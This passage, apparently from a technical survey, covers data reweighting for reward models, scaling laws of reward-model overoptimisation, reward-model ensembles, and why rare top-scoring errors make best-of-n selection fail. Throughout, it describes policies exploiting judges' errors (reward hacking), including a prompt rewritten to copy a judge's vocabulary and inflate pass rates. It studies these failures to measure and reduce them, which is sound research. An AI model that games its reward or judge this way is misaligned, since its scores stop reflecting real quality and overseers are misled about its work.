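The judge learns different things from the same training data in the two cases. Suppose the validation gradient (1, 0) comes from comparisons about factual accuracy and (0, 1) from comparisons about safety. With the accuracy examples, the weighted training gradient is (0.72, 0.07), and a small step lowers both losses, though the safety loss hardly changes. With the safety examples, the gradient is (−0.26, 0.77), and the step lowers the safety loss but raises the accuracy loss, which equal weights would have lowered. A validation set with equal parts of both has the gradient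 (0.5, 0.5) and gives weights of 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The step then lowers both losses by similar amounts. The judge can get worse at anything the validation set leaves out without this affecting the weights.

### How much the validation examples matter

In one test of the method, Ren and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They changed 40% of the training labels to a single "background" class and kept 10 clean images per class for validation. Ordinary training reached 59.5% accuracy on test images, and reweighting reached 86.7%. A much simpler method, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same 100 clean images, reached 85.2%.

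In a second experiment, the wrong labels were spread evenly over all classes, and there were 1,000 clean images. Reweighting raised accuracy from 68.0% to 86.9%, but random weights, which use no validation data, reached 86.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which stops the model from memorising wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the learned weights still beat random weights by about three points. Random weights take almost no effort to try, and without that baseline a developer could credit the validation set with a gain it did not cause.

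The choice of validation examples can matter more than the reweighting method. Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, kept the reweighting algorithm and the labelling budget fixed and changed only how they picked the examples. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they had 20 clean labels and always used 10 of them on randomly chosen images. With 60% of the training labels systematically wrong, test accuracy was 76.4% when they used the other 10 on the images the model was least certain about, and 85.7% when they chose those images at random too.

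The paper's own method reached 94.3%. It selects examples whose gradients align strongly, positively or negatively, with those of many training examples, because such examples clearly raise or lower those training examples' weights. In practice, it groups the training gradients into clusters and obtains a clean label for the example nearest the centre of each cluster. Picking uncertain examples, a common way to reduce labelling, did worse than random choice in six of the seven experiments with wrong labels. The clustering method's advantage over random choice ranged from less than one point on one easy task to 8.6 points on MNIST.

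The outer problem can also use a different loss from ordinary training. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, computed the validation loss on images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause mistakes. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy over earlier methods by up to 5% on altered images and up to 6% on unaltered ones. They used a small neural network to calculate each example's weight from how confidently the classifier separated the correct class from each of the others, rather than learning a separate weight for each example.

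### Reweighting preference data

Qu and colleagues used a similar small network for preference data with wrong labels. They worked with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a reward implied by the policy, $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before DPO training. The network takes the sum and the difference of the two answers' implied rewards and returns a weight between 0 and 1.

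They trained Llama-2-7B on about 93,000 comparisons of summaries and 152,000 of dialogue replies, after flipping 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random. One version learned the weights of its training comparisons from a clean validation set of 256 pairs for summaries or 512 for dialogue. To clean the set, they reversed a label when three language models all judged it wrong.

A second version needed no clean labels. It translated each prompt into Chinese and back, then trained the weights so that the policy would rank the two answers to the resulting prompt the same way it had confidently ranked them for the original. A third version used a fixed formula that gives more weight to labels the policy already agrees with. GPT-5.1 compared each version's outputs with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, and the table gives the share each version won.

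| Data and flipped labels | Clean validation set | Translated prompts | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 52.8% | 61.6% | 55.0% |
| Summaries, 30% | 61.9% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| Summaries, 40% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 49.4% |
| Dialogue, 20% | 58.9% | 65.1% | 62.6% |
| Dialogue, 30% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 63.9% |
| Dialogue, 40% | 39.0% | 40.6% | 37.5% |

Many comparisons were ties, so even in the last row every version won at least twice as often as it lost. The standard error of each figure is about 1.7 points, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. The clean validation set clearly beat the fixed formula in two of the six settings, and with 20% of labels flipped it did no better than the formula. Qu and colleagues point out that a small set can have correct labels and still not represent the full range of preferences.

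The learned weights separated correct pairs from flipped ones less clearly as noise increased. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the version without clean labels gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33, which reduces the flipped pairs' share of the total weight from 20% to about 10%. For dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the share barely changed. Random flips are also an easy kind of error to correct. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, their mistakes form a pattern that the policy can learn, and a method that gives more weight to labels consistent with the policy could reinforce that pattern.

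*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) uses the nested structure to train a reward model for domains with no preference data. The inner problem fine-tunes a policy on example texts, weighting each text by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its reward. The outer problem adjusts the reward model until the fine-tuned policy assigns higher probability to the preferred answer in each comparison. The comparisons serve as the validation set, and the reward model supplies the weights.

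Jia tested the method on 22 domains, 4 of product reviews and 18 of Reddit questions, without training on comparisons from any of them. The resulting policies ranked 86% of comparisons correctly for reviews and 75% for questions. On average, GPT-4 preferred their answers to the ones people had favoured in 67% of cases, compared with 60% for PPO with a reward model trained in the usual way on the same comparisons. Both methods had example answers from the new domain, but no preferences.

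In *ScaleBiO*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learned one weight for each data source instead of one for each example, which made the method practical for models with 32 billion parameters. In a small test, half of the training data was in English and half in Chinese, while the validation set was 60% Chinese. The learned weights came close to the ideal 60:40 split. In a larger test, they drew 20,000 training examples from ten sources and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B to solve mathematical problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was 87.1% with learned weights and 78.1% with equal weights.

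The experiments in *ScaleBiO* used example answers rather than comparisons, but the method could also weight the sources of a reward model's training data. Pan and colleagues found that the best weights differed considerably between model families, so a developer who changes the base model should relearn the weights. They also warn that tuning weights to a single validation loss may produce a model that neglects safety, as in the two-parameter example above.

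None of this work on language models tests a reweighted reward model as a judge under strong optimisation. DPO has no separate judge, Jia's policies learn from fixed texts, and ScaleBiO trains no judge. It is still unknown whether a policy would find fewer errors in such a reward model when sampling its own outputs.

### Losing the validation set as a measure

Validation examples become training data once they are used to set the weights. Ren and colleagues proved that if the training steps are small enough and each one uses the whole validation set, the validation loss never rises. A falling validation loss is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge will do on new examples. To monitor training, Ren and colleagues set aside another 5,000 images that had no influence on the weights.

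Learning weights from validation examples can overfit the validation set more than picking from a list of prompts does. Comparing fifty prompts uses fifty validation scores, while Ren and colleagues used a validation gradient at each of 60,000 or more steps. When none of the training labels were wrong, their method did slightly worse than ordinary training, which they attribute to the peculiarities of the small validation sample. Learning ten source weights, as in ScaleBiO, leaves much less room for overfitting than learning a weight for every example. Both approaches need a separate labelled set for learning the weights, in addition to the usual validation and test sets.

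### Errors in the clean set

A wrong label in the validation set does more damage than one in the training set, because it affects the weights of many training examples. The summary experiment by Qu and colleagues used about 360 training comparisons for each validation comparison.

The Bradley-Terry loss makes this worse. If a reward model correctly scores one answer two points above another, a correctly labelled comparison contributes a gradient proportional to $1-\sigma(2) = 0.12$. If the label is reversed, the gradient points the other way and is proportional to $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. One wrong label therefore cancels about seven correct ones of the same kind. If such errors turned the validation gradient in the table from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), all the weight would move to the second training example, which previously had none.

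Errors that follow a pattern are harder to notice. If the experts who checked the validation set favour long answers, the method will give more weight to training comparisons in which a long answer won. The judge will learn the same preference and still score well on any test set that the same experts labelled. Having three language models check the labels, as Qu and colleagues did, does not remove a bias that all three share.

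### Weights that collapse onto a few examples

Many bilevel methods update the weights and the model together, and carry the weights over from one step to the next. Ivanova and Ablin showed that this can leave nearly all the weight on a handful of training examples. If the weights change much faster than the model, each example's alignment with the validation gradient stays almost constant over many updates. A common update multiplies each weight by the exponential of its example's alignment and rescales the weights to sum to one, so small differences in alignment compound. With the alignments 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 from the table and equal starting weights, ten such updates give the first example more than 99.9% of the weight.

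The proof covers models whose loss has a single minimum, such as a linear activation probe trained with a penalty on large parameters. Ivanova and Ablin found that, for a fixed model, if the data weights converge, the number of non-zero weights generally does not exceed the number of model parameters. This limit has little effect for a reward model with billions of parameters, but it could matter for a small probe.

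They also tested a linear classifier on 8,000 MNIST images, 90% of which had wrong labels. The result depended on the ratio of the data weights' learning rate to the model's. At ratios from 0.1 to 100, the method picked out the 800 clean images and came close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on those alone. At lower ratios, the data weights had hardly moved after 12,000 steps, and accuracy stayed near 10%. At higher ratios, the weights became concentrated on a few images, in the extreme case on only one. Training at a ratio of 0.1 took about a thousand times as long as at 100, so choosing a low ratio for safety can make training much slower.

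Ren and colleagues' method avoids this compounding because it calculates the weights from scratch for each batch, although a few examples can still dominate a single step. Accuracy is a poor sign of collapse. In the MNIST test, the classifier whose weight ended up on one image was still far more accurate than one trained on that image alone, because it had learned from the others before the collapse. The entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i w_i \log w_i$, is a more direct check, and its exponential can be read as the effective number of examples. For the weights 0.89, 0 and 0.11, that number is 1.4.

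## What happens when a policy is optimised against a fixed reward model

Once developers have chosen a judge, they usually leave it unchanged while they optimise a policy against it. Tracking the real quality of the outputs through a long optimisation would take a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters.

### A gold reward model in place of people

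Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was better. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and held out the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model.

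Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The table shows answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
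| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The path for a single question is erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average. The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so it is an imperfect substitute for a person. The experiment treats its score as the truth, so the results leave out any harm from labellers' own misjudgements.

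### Two laws and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the average gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first is for best-of-n, where the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the losses build up later.

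Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$, where its height is $\beta d$.

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the gain in gold reward peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4 and takes about 147 samples per prompt. The gain falls to 0.53 at 60,000 samples and to zero at about 24 million, where $d = 4$. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is 20 and falls to zero when it is 148.

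Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. However, they found both formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the initial policy because its slope becomes infinite there. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106.

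PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain and the same overoptimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest expected reward any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit on a summarisation task and a safety task, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. The limit applies to whatever score the policy optimises, so a method that raises a proxy reward efficiently can exploit the proxy's errors just as efficiently.

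KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. Policy size mattered less than they expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

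### Validation loss and the KL penalty

With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the proxies' validation loss was barely better than the 0.693 of random guessing, and optimising against them raised the gold reward only a little. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 and left the gold reward unchanged. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and clearly raised the gold reward.

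Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. If so, a developer could choose a reward model by validation loss alone. They compared each proxy's validation loss with the gold reward of its best-of-1,000 answers, and described the result as only weak evidence for the idea. The conditions were also favourable, since all the proxies shared one architecture and one source of comparisons, and the labels had no noise.

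At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, much as ending training sooner would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

A weak KL penalty is risky because it magnifies the reward model's errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's initial probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If the reward model overrates an output by one point, the error contributes a factor of $\exp(1/\lambda)$, which is 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$.

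### Why independent noise cannot cause the fall

Let the gold reward $X$ and the independent noise $Z$ follow normal distributions with mean zero, and let the proxy be $P = X + Z$, as in regressional Goodhart. The best prediction of $X$ from $P$ is $cP$, where $c$ makes the remaining error uncorrelated with $P$:

$$\text{Cov}(X - cP,\, P) = \text{Var}(X) - c\,\big(\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)\big) = 0.$$

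Because all the variables are jointly normal, an error uncorrelated with $P$ is also independent of it and averages zero at every value of $P$. Solving for $c$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid P = p] = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}\; p.$$

The fraction is always positive, so independent noise alone cannot make the gold reward fall. If both variances are 1, the best of 50 samples has an expected proxy score of 3.2 and an expected gold reward of 1.6, and the best of 500 has 4.3 and 2.1. The gap between proxy score and gold reward widens while the gold reward is still rising, so a widening gap does not by itself show overoptimisation.

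Gao and colleagues proved that nearly the same formula holds for any noise confined to a narrow range, though it can fail for heavy-tailed noise. They therefore attribute the fall and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart. Noise instead lowers $\alpha$, and they calculate that repeated rounds of training with fresh comparisons would not recover that loss.

### The pattern without a separate reward model

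Methods such as DPO train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall with DPO and two similar methods. They trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, under seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with those in the dataset. Under loose constraints, policies often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

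The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so the results support a hump-shaped curve more strongly than they support either exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how accurately each policy's implied reward ranked the comparisons. Among policies of the same size, this accuracy was not visibly related to the quality of the policy's summaries. This is evidence against relying on a validation score, but the reward and the policy are the same network in these methods, so the result may not hold for a separate reward model.

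### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

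The argument treats the gold rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with KL divergence $K$ from the initial policy can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The amount of data also limits the gain, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2M$ answers, whose expected reward grows as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$. The full version of the argument multiplies $M$ by the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt.

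To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

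A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, so the results for this proxy do not distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The square-root form fitted the larger proxies better, by a small but statistically significant margin. One smooth curve fits the data down to 600 comparisons, so the threshold near 2,000 was probably specific to the models Gao and colleagues used.

Under this law, returns to labelling diminish quickly, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The law also implies that the KL budget should grow with $\log M$. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, this means drawing about twice as many samples per prompt when the number of comparisons doubles. The experiments reweighted or selected existing samples and did not train policies, so the rule remains untested for PPO and GRPO. The law describes how high the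 gold reward peaks, but not how steeply it falls afterwards.

### Two faulty judges and five possible outputs

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising in an example small enough to calculate exactly. The policy can produce only five outputs, and two proxies score them incorrectly in different ways.

| Output | Initial probability | Gold reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
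|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, while proxy B overrates the most common one. The initial policy's average gold reward is 0.31.

Changing the policy's weights can shift probability freely among the five outputs. Wahi represents this with the factor $\exp(r/\lambda)$ from the ideal policy above. Selection means best-of-n with up to 4,096 samples. Wahi models prompting as shifts of limited size along one fixed direction, towards or away from the rarer outputs. These are simplified stand-ins, and Wahi did not train or prompt a real model. The table gives the gold reward at its peak and at the end of optimisation.

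| Method | Proxy A, highest | Proxy A, end | Proxy B, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Against proxy A, selection does best with 8 samples and gets worse with more, because it finds output e more often. Prompting loses almost nothing because it cannot put all the probability on e. That limit does not protect against proxy B, which misscores an output the policy already produces half the time. The harm depends on whether a method can reach the outputs the judge misscores, and no method is safest in general.

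On a validation set of pairs of different outputs drawn from the initial policy, proxy A would rank 94% of pairs correctly and proxy B only 21%. A developer would reject proxy B and probably accept proxy A. But choosing the best of 100 samples according to proxy A gives an expected gold reward of 0.29, which is worse than not optimising. Every pair that proxy A ranks wrongly contains d or e, which together make up 4% of the initial policy's outputs.

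The example also shows that the KL formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound. With 4,096 samples, the formula gives 7.3, but the true divergence is 5.3, because a policy that always produces e cannot move any further toward it.

Prompts can exploit judges in practice too. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23% to 80%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

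### What ensembles of reward models fix

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the scores, so an error in one model has less effect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a gold reward model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

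Best-of-n did not overoptimise the lowest score or the penalised mean at up to 12,500 samples, but it did overoptimise the plain mean when labels were noisy. With PPO, the first two scores also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably.

Because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition and the label errors were random, that experiment could not show what happens when every reward model learns the same bias from human labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining runs. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on validation data. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%,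 with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to select summaries. A larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than one from the initial policy in 90% of cases when the five came from different pretraining runs and 87.3% when they shared one, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. Differences in pretraining therefore helped more than differences in fine-tuning, but pretraining several models takes a lot of compute.

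Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared errors. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble the share was roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length, whereas policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

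Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit as a formula. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of their mean score has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 60% of a single judge's, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 50%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected in the whole set.

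Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the gold reward lost by using an ensemble of $J$ reward models shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$, but only if the models are correct on average, which they are not if they share a bias.

Disagreement between judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an output by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the output were that much better. Penalising disagreement therefore protects only against mistakes that the judges don't share. Afrin and Shihab tested five judges selecting among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematical problems, and found no way of combining the scores that clearly beat the plain mean. The mean picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems and the best single judge for 7.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

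*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average verdict of four language models, one of which was the policy itself. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The decline was visible only because GSM8K problems have known answers.

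## Why average accuracy misses errors among the highest-scoring outputs

Ranking accuracy weights every pair of validation outputs equally, but best-of-n results depend mainly on the judge's accuracy near the top of its ranking. A judge can be right about nearly all outputs and still select bad ones, as Wahi's proxy A did despite ranking 94% of pairs correctly. The size of this risk depends on the number of samples and the kind of errors the judge makes.

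### Best-of-n in score quantiles

For a given prompt, an output's score quantile $u$ is the share of the policy's outputs that score lower. If no outputs tie, a randomly sampled output is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples lies below quantile $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the winner's quantile the density $n u^{n-1}$. If $Q(u)$ is the mean true reward of outputs at quantile $u$, the expected true reward of the winner is

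$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

With one sample, every quantile has equal weight and $V$ is the policy's average reward. With 64 samples, the highest-scoring 1% of outputs have a weight of $1 - 0.99^{64} = 0.47$, nearly half the total. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that $V$ depends only on how the judge ranks outputs, so rescaling its scores does not change $V$.

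Training with a KL penalty also strongly favours the highest-scoring outputs. If the reward is the score quantile and the penalty strength $\lambda$ is 1/64, the ideal policy draws 47% of its outputs from the top 1%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated what happens when a proxy ranks part of the range in reverse. Reversing the order of the best outputs did little harm at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapsed at a larger one. A proxy that ranked only the best 10% correctly came close to the optimum at moderate divergence. However, that calculation excludes the error that matters most in practice, which is a bad output scoring in the top 10%.

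Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against grading rubrics written by GPT-4.1. In all four comparisons, rubrics refined to separate two excellent answers gave win rates 0.3 to 4.1 points higher than rubrics refined on two good ones.

One more sample changes the result only if it beats the best output so far. For any level $u$, the previous best lies below $u$ with probability $u^n$, and the new output lies above it with probability $1-u$. The gain is therefore

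$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u),$$

where $dQ(u)$ is the change in $Q$ at $u$. The weight $u^n(1-u)$ peaks at $u = n/(n+1)$, so the 65th sample helps mainly if $Q$ is still rising around the 98.5th percentile. If $Q$ never falls, extra samples never hurt.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use "hacking threshold" for the point after which more optimisation lowers the true reward. They describe four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and steady decline. Their theorem is that the expected reward turns at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 0 for outputs in the bottom half of proxy scores, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th and 1 above that. When we choose the highest-scoring sample, the expected true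 reward turns twice: it rises to 0.93 with 6 samples, falls to 0.10 with 1,000 and rises to almost 1 with 100,000.

Gui and colleagues proved that $V$ has no more turns than $Q$. Stopping at the first decline therefore finds the best number of samples if $Q$ has a single peak, but may miss it otherwise. Averaging over easy prompts that peak early and hard prompts that peak late can also produce several turns.

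Khalaf and colleagues use the identity to choose how much to optimise. Their method, HedgeTune, estimates $Q$ from outputs that have both a proxy score and a true reward, then solves for the $n$ at which $V$ stops rising. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the samples with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward in the top 5% of scores. From about 50 samples onwards, the tuned soft version gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

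### Defects too rare to appear in a validation set

Suppose two judges differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking. The winner falls in that fraction with probability $1-(1-\delta)^n$, so Gui and colleagues bound the difference between the expected rewards by

$$|V(n) - V'(n)| \le (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\big(1-(1-\delta)^n\big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible true rewards. In the table below, the sound judge has $Q(u) = 0.3 + 0.5u$. The flawed judge is the same except that the outputs in its top 0.1% are worthless.

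| Samples | Chance that the winner is in the top 0.1% | Expected reward, sound judge | Expected reward, flawed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The flawed judge does best when choosing from about 24 samples, and with 1,000 it does much worse than a random choice. Ranking accuracy would barely reflect this flaw. Only 0.2% of random pairs include an output from the top 0.1%, so the flaw can change ranking accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Even with 10,000 comparisons, the standard error at 85% accuracy is nearly twice that.

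A validation set of 1,000 random outputs contains one such output on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer would need about 3,000 random outputs to be 95% sure of including at least one, unless they deliberately add more high-scoring outputs. Gui and colleagues also proved that measuring a best-of-n curve up to some number of samples cannot rule out a fall at larger numbers.

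Pass-or-fail judges give many outputs the same score, so quantiles are less useful for them, but extra sampling causes a related problem. By Bayes' rule, the share of passes that are wrong is $(1-\alpha)\epsilon/\rho$, where $\alpha$ is the share of correct answers, $\epsilon$ the false acceptance rate and $\rho$ the overall pass rate. Suppose the judge passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 1% of its passes are wrong. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, 91% are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that in mathematical reasoning, the more attempts a policy needed before an answer passed, the more often human experts judged the pass mistaken.

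### Four kinds of scoring error

Whether $Q$ falls at the top depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct. A correct answer has a true reward of 1, a wrong answer has a true reward of 0, and the judge's score is the true reward plus a random error. A score of 4 could come from a correct answer with an error of 3 or a wrong answer with an error of 4. The probability that the answer is correct depends on how much rarer an error of 4 is than an error of 3.

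The table gives this probability for four kinds of error. The errors have a standard deviation of 1, except in the last column, where it is 1.5 for wrong answers. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed | Gaussian, larger on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
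| 6 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.60 | under 0.001 |

With Gaussian errors, each extra point of error is rarer than the last by a growing factor. A high enough score is therefore much more likely to come from a correct answer with a smaller error than from an incorrect answer with a larger one, so drawing more samples keeps helping. This agrees with the earlier result that independent Gaussian noise cannot make the gold reward fall. But the improvement is slow, because the largest error among $n$ samples grows only with the square root of $\log n$.

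With Laplace errors, each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor, here 4.1. A score of 10 is therefore no better evidence of a correct answer than a score of 2, and accuracy levels off at 80% as scores rise.

With this judge's heavy-tailed errors, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as common as an error of 10. An extreme score then carries almost no information about the answer, and accuracy falls back towards the average of 50%. The judge is the most reliable of the four at a score of 2, so it could perform best on a validation set of ordinary outputs. In a similar example with Student-t errors, Gui and colleagues calculated that the best number of samples was 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. They also proved that if even a tiny share of outputs have heavy-tailed errors, those outputs eventually dominate the top scores, and a smaller share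 only delays the fall.

When a judge's errors vary more on wrong answers than on correct ones, nearly all extreme scores belong to wrong answers. With a large enough n, best-of-n then picks a correct answer less often than random choice would, even when the errors are Gaussian and correct answers score higher on average. When true rewards lie on a continuous scale, increasing n moves the selected answer's true reward towards the level at which the judge's errors vary most, provided there is only one such level.

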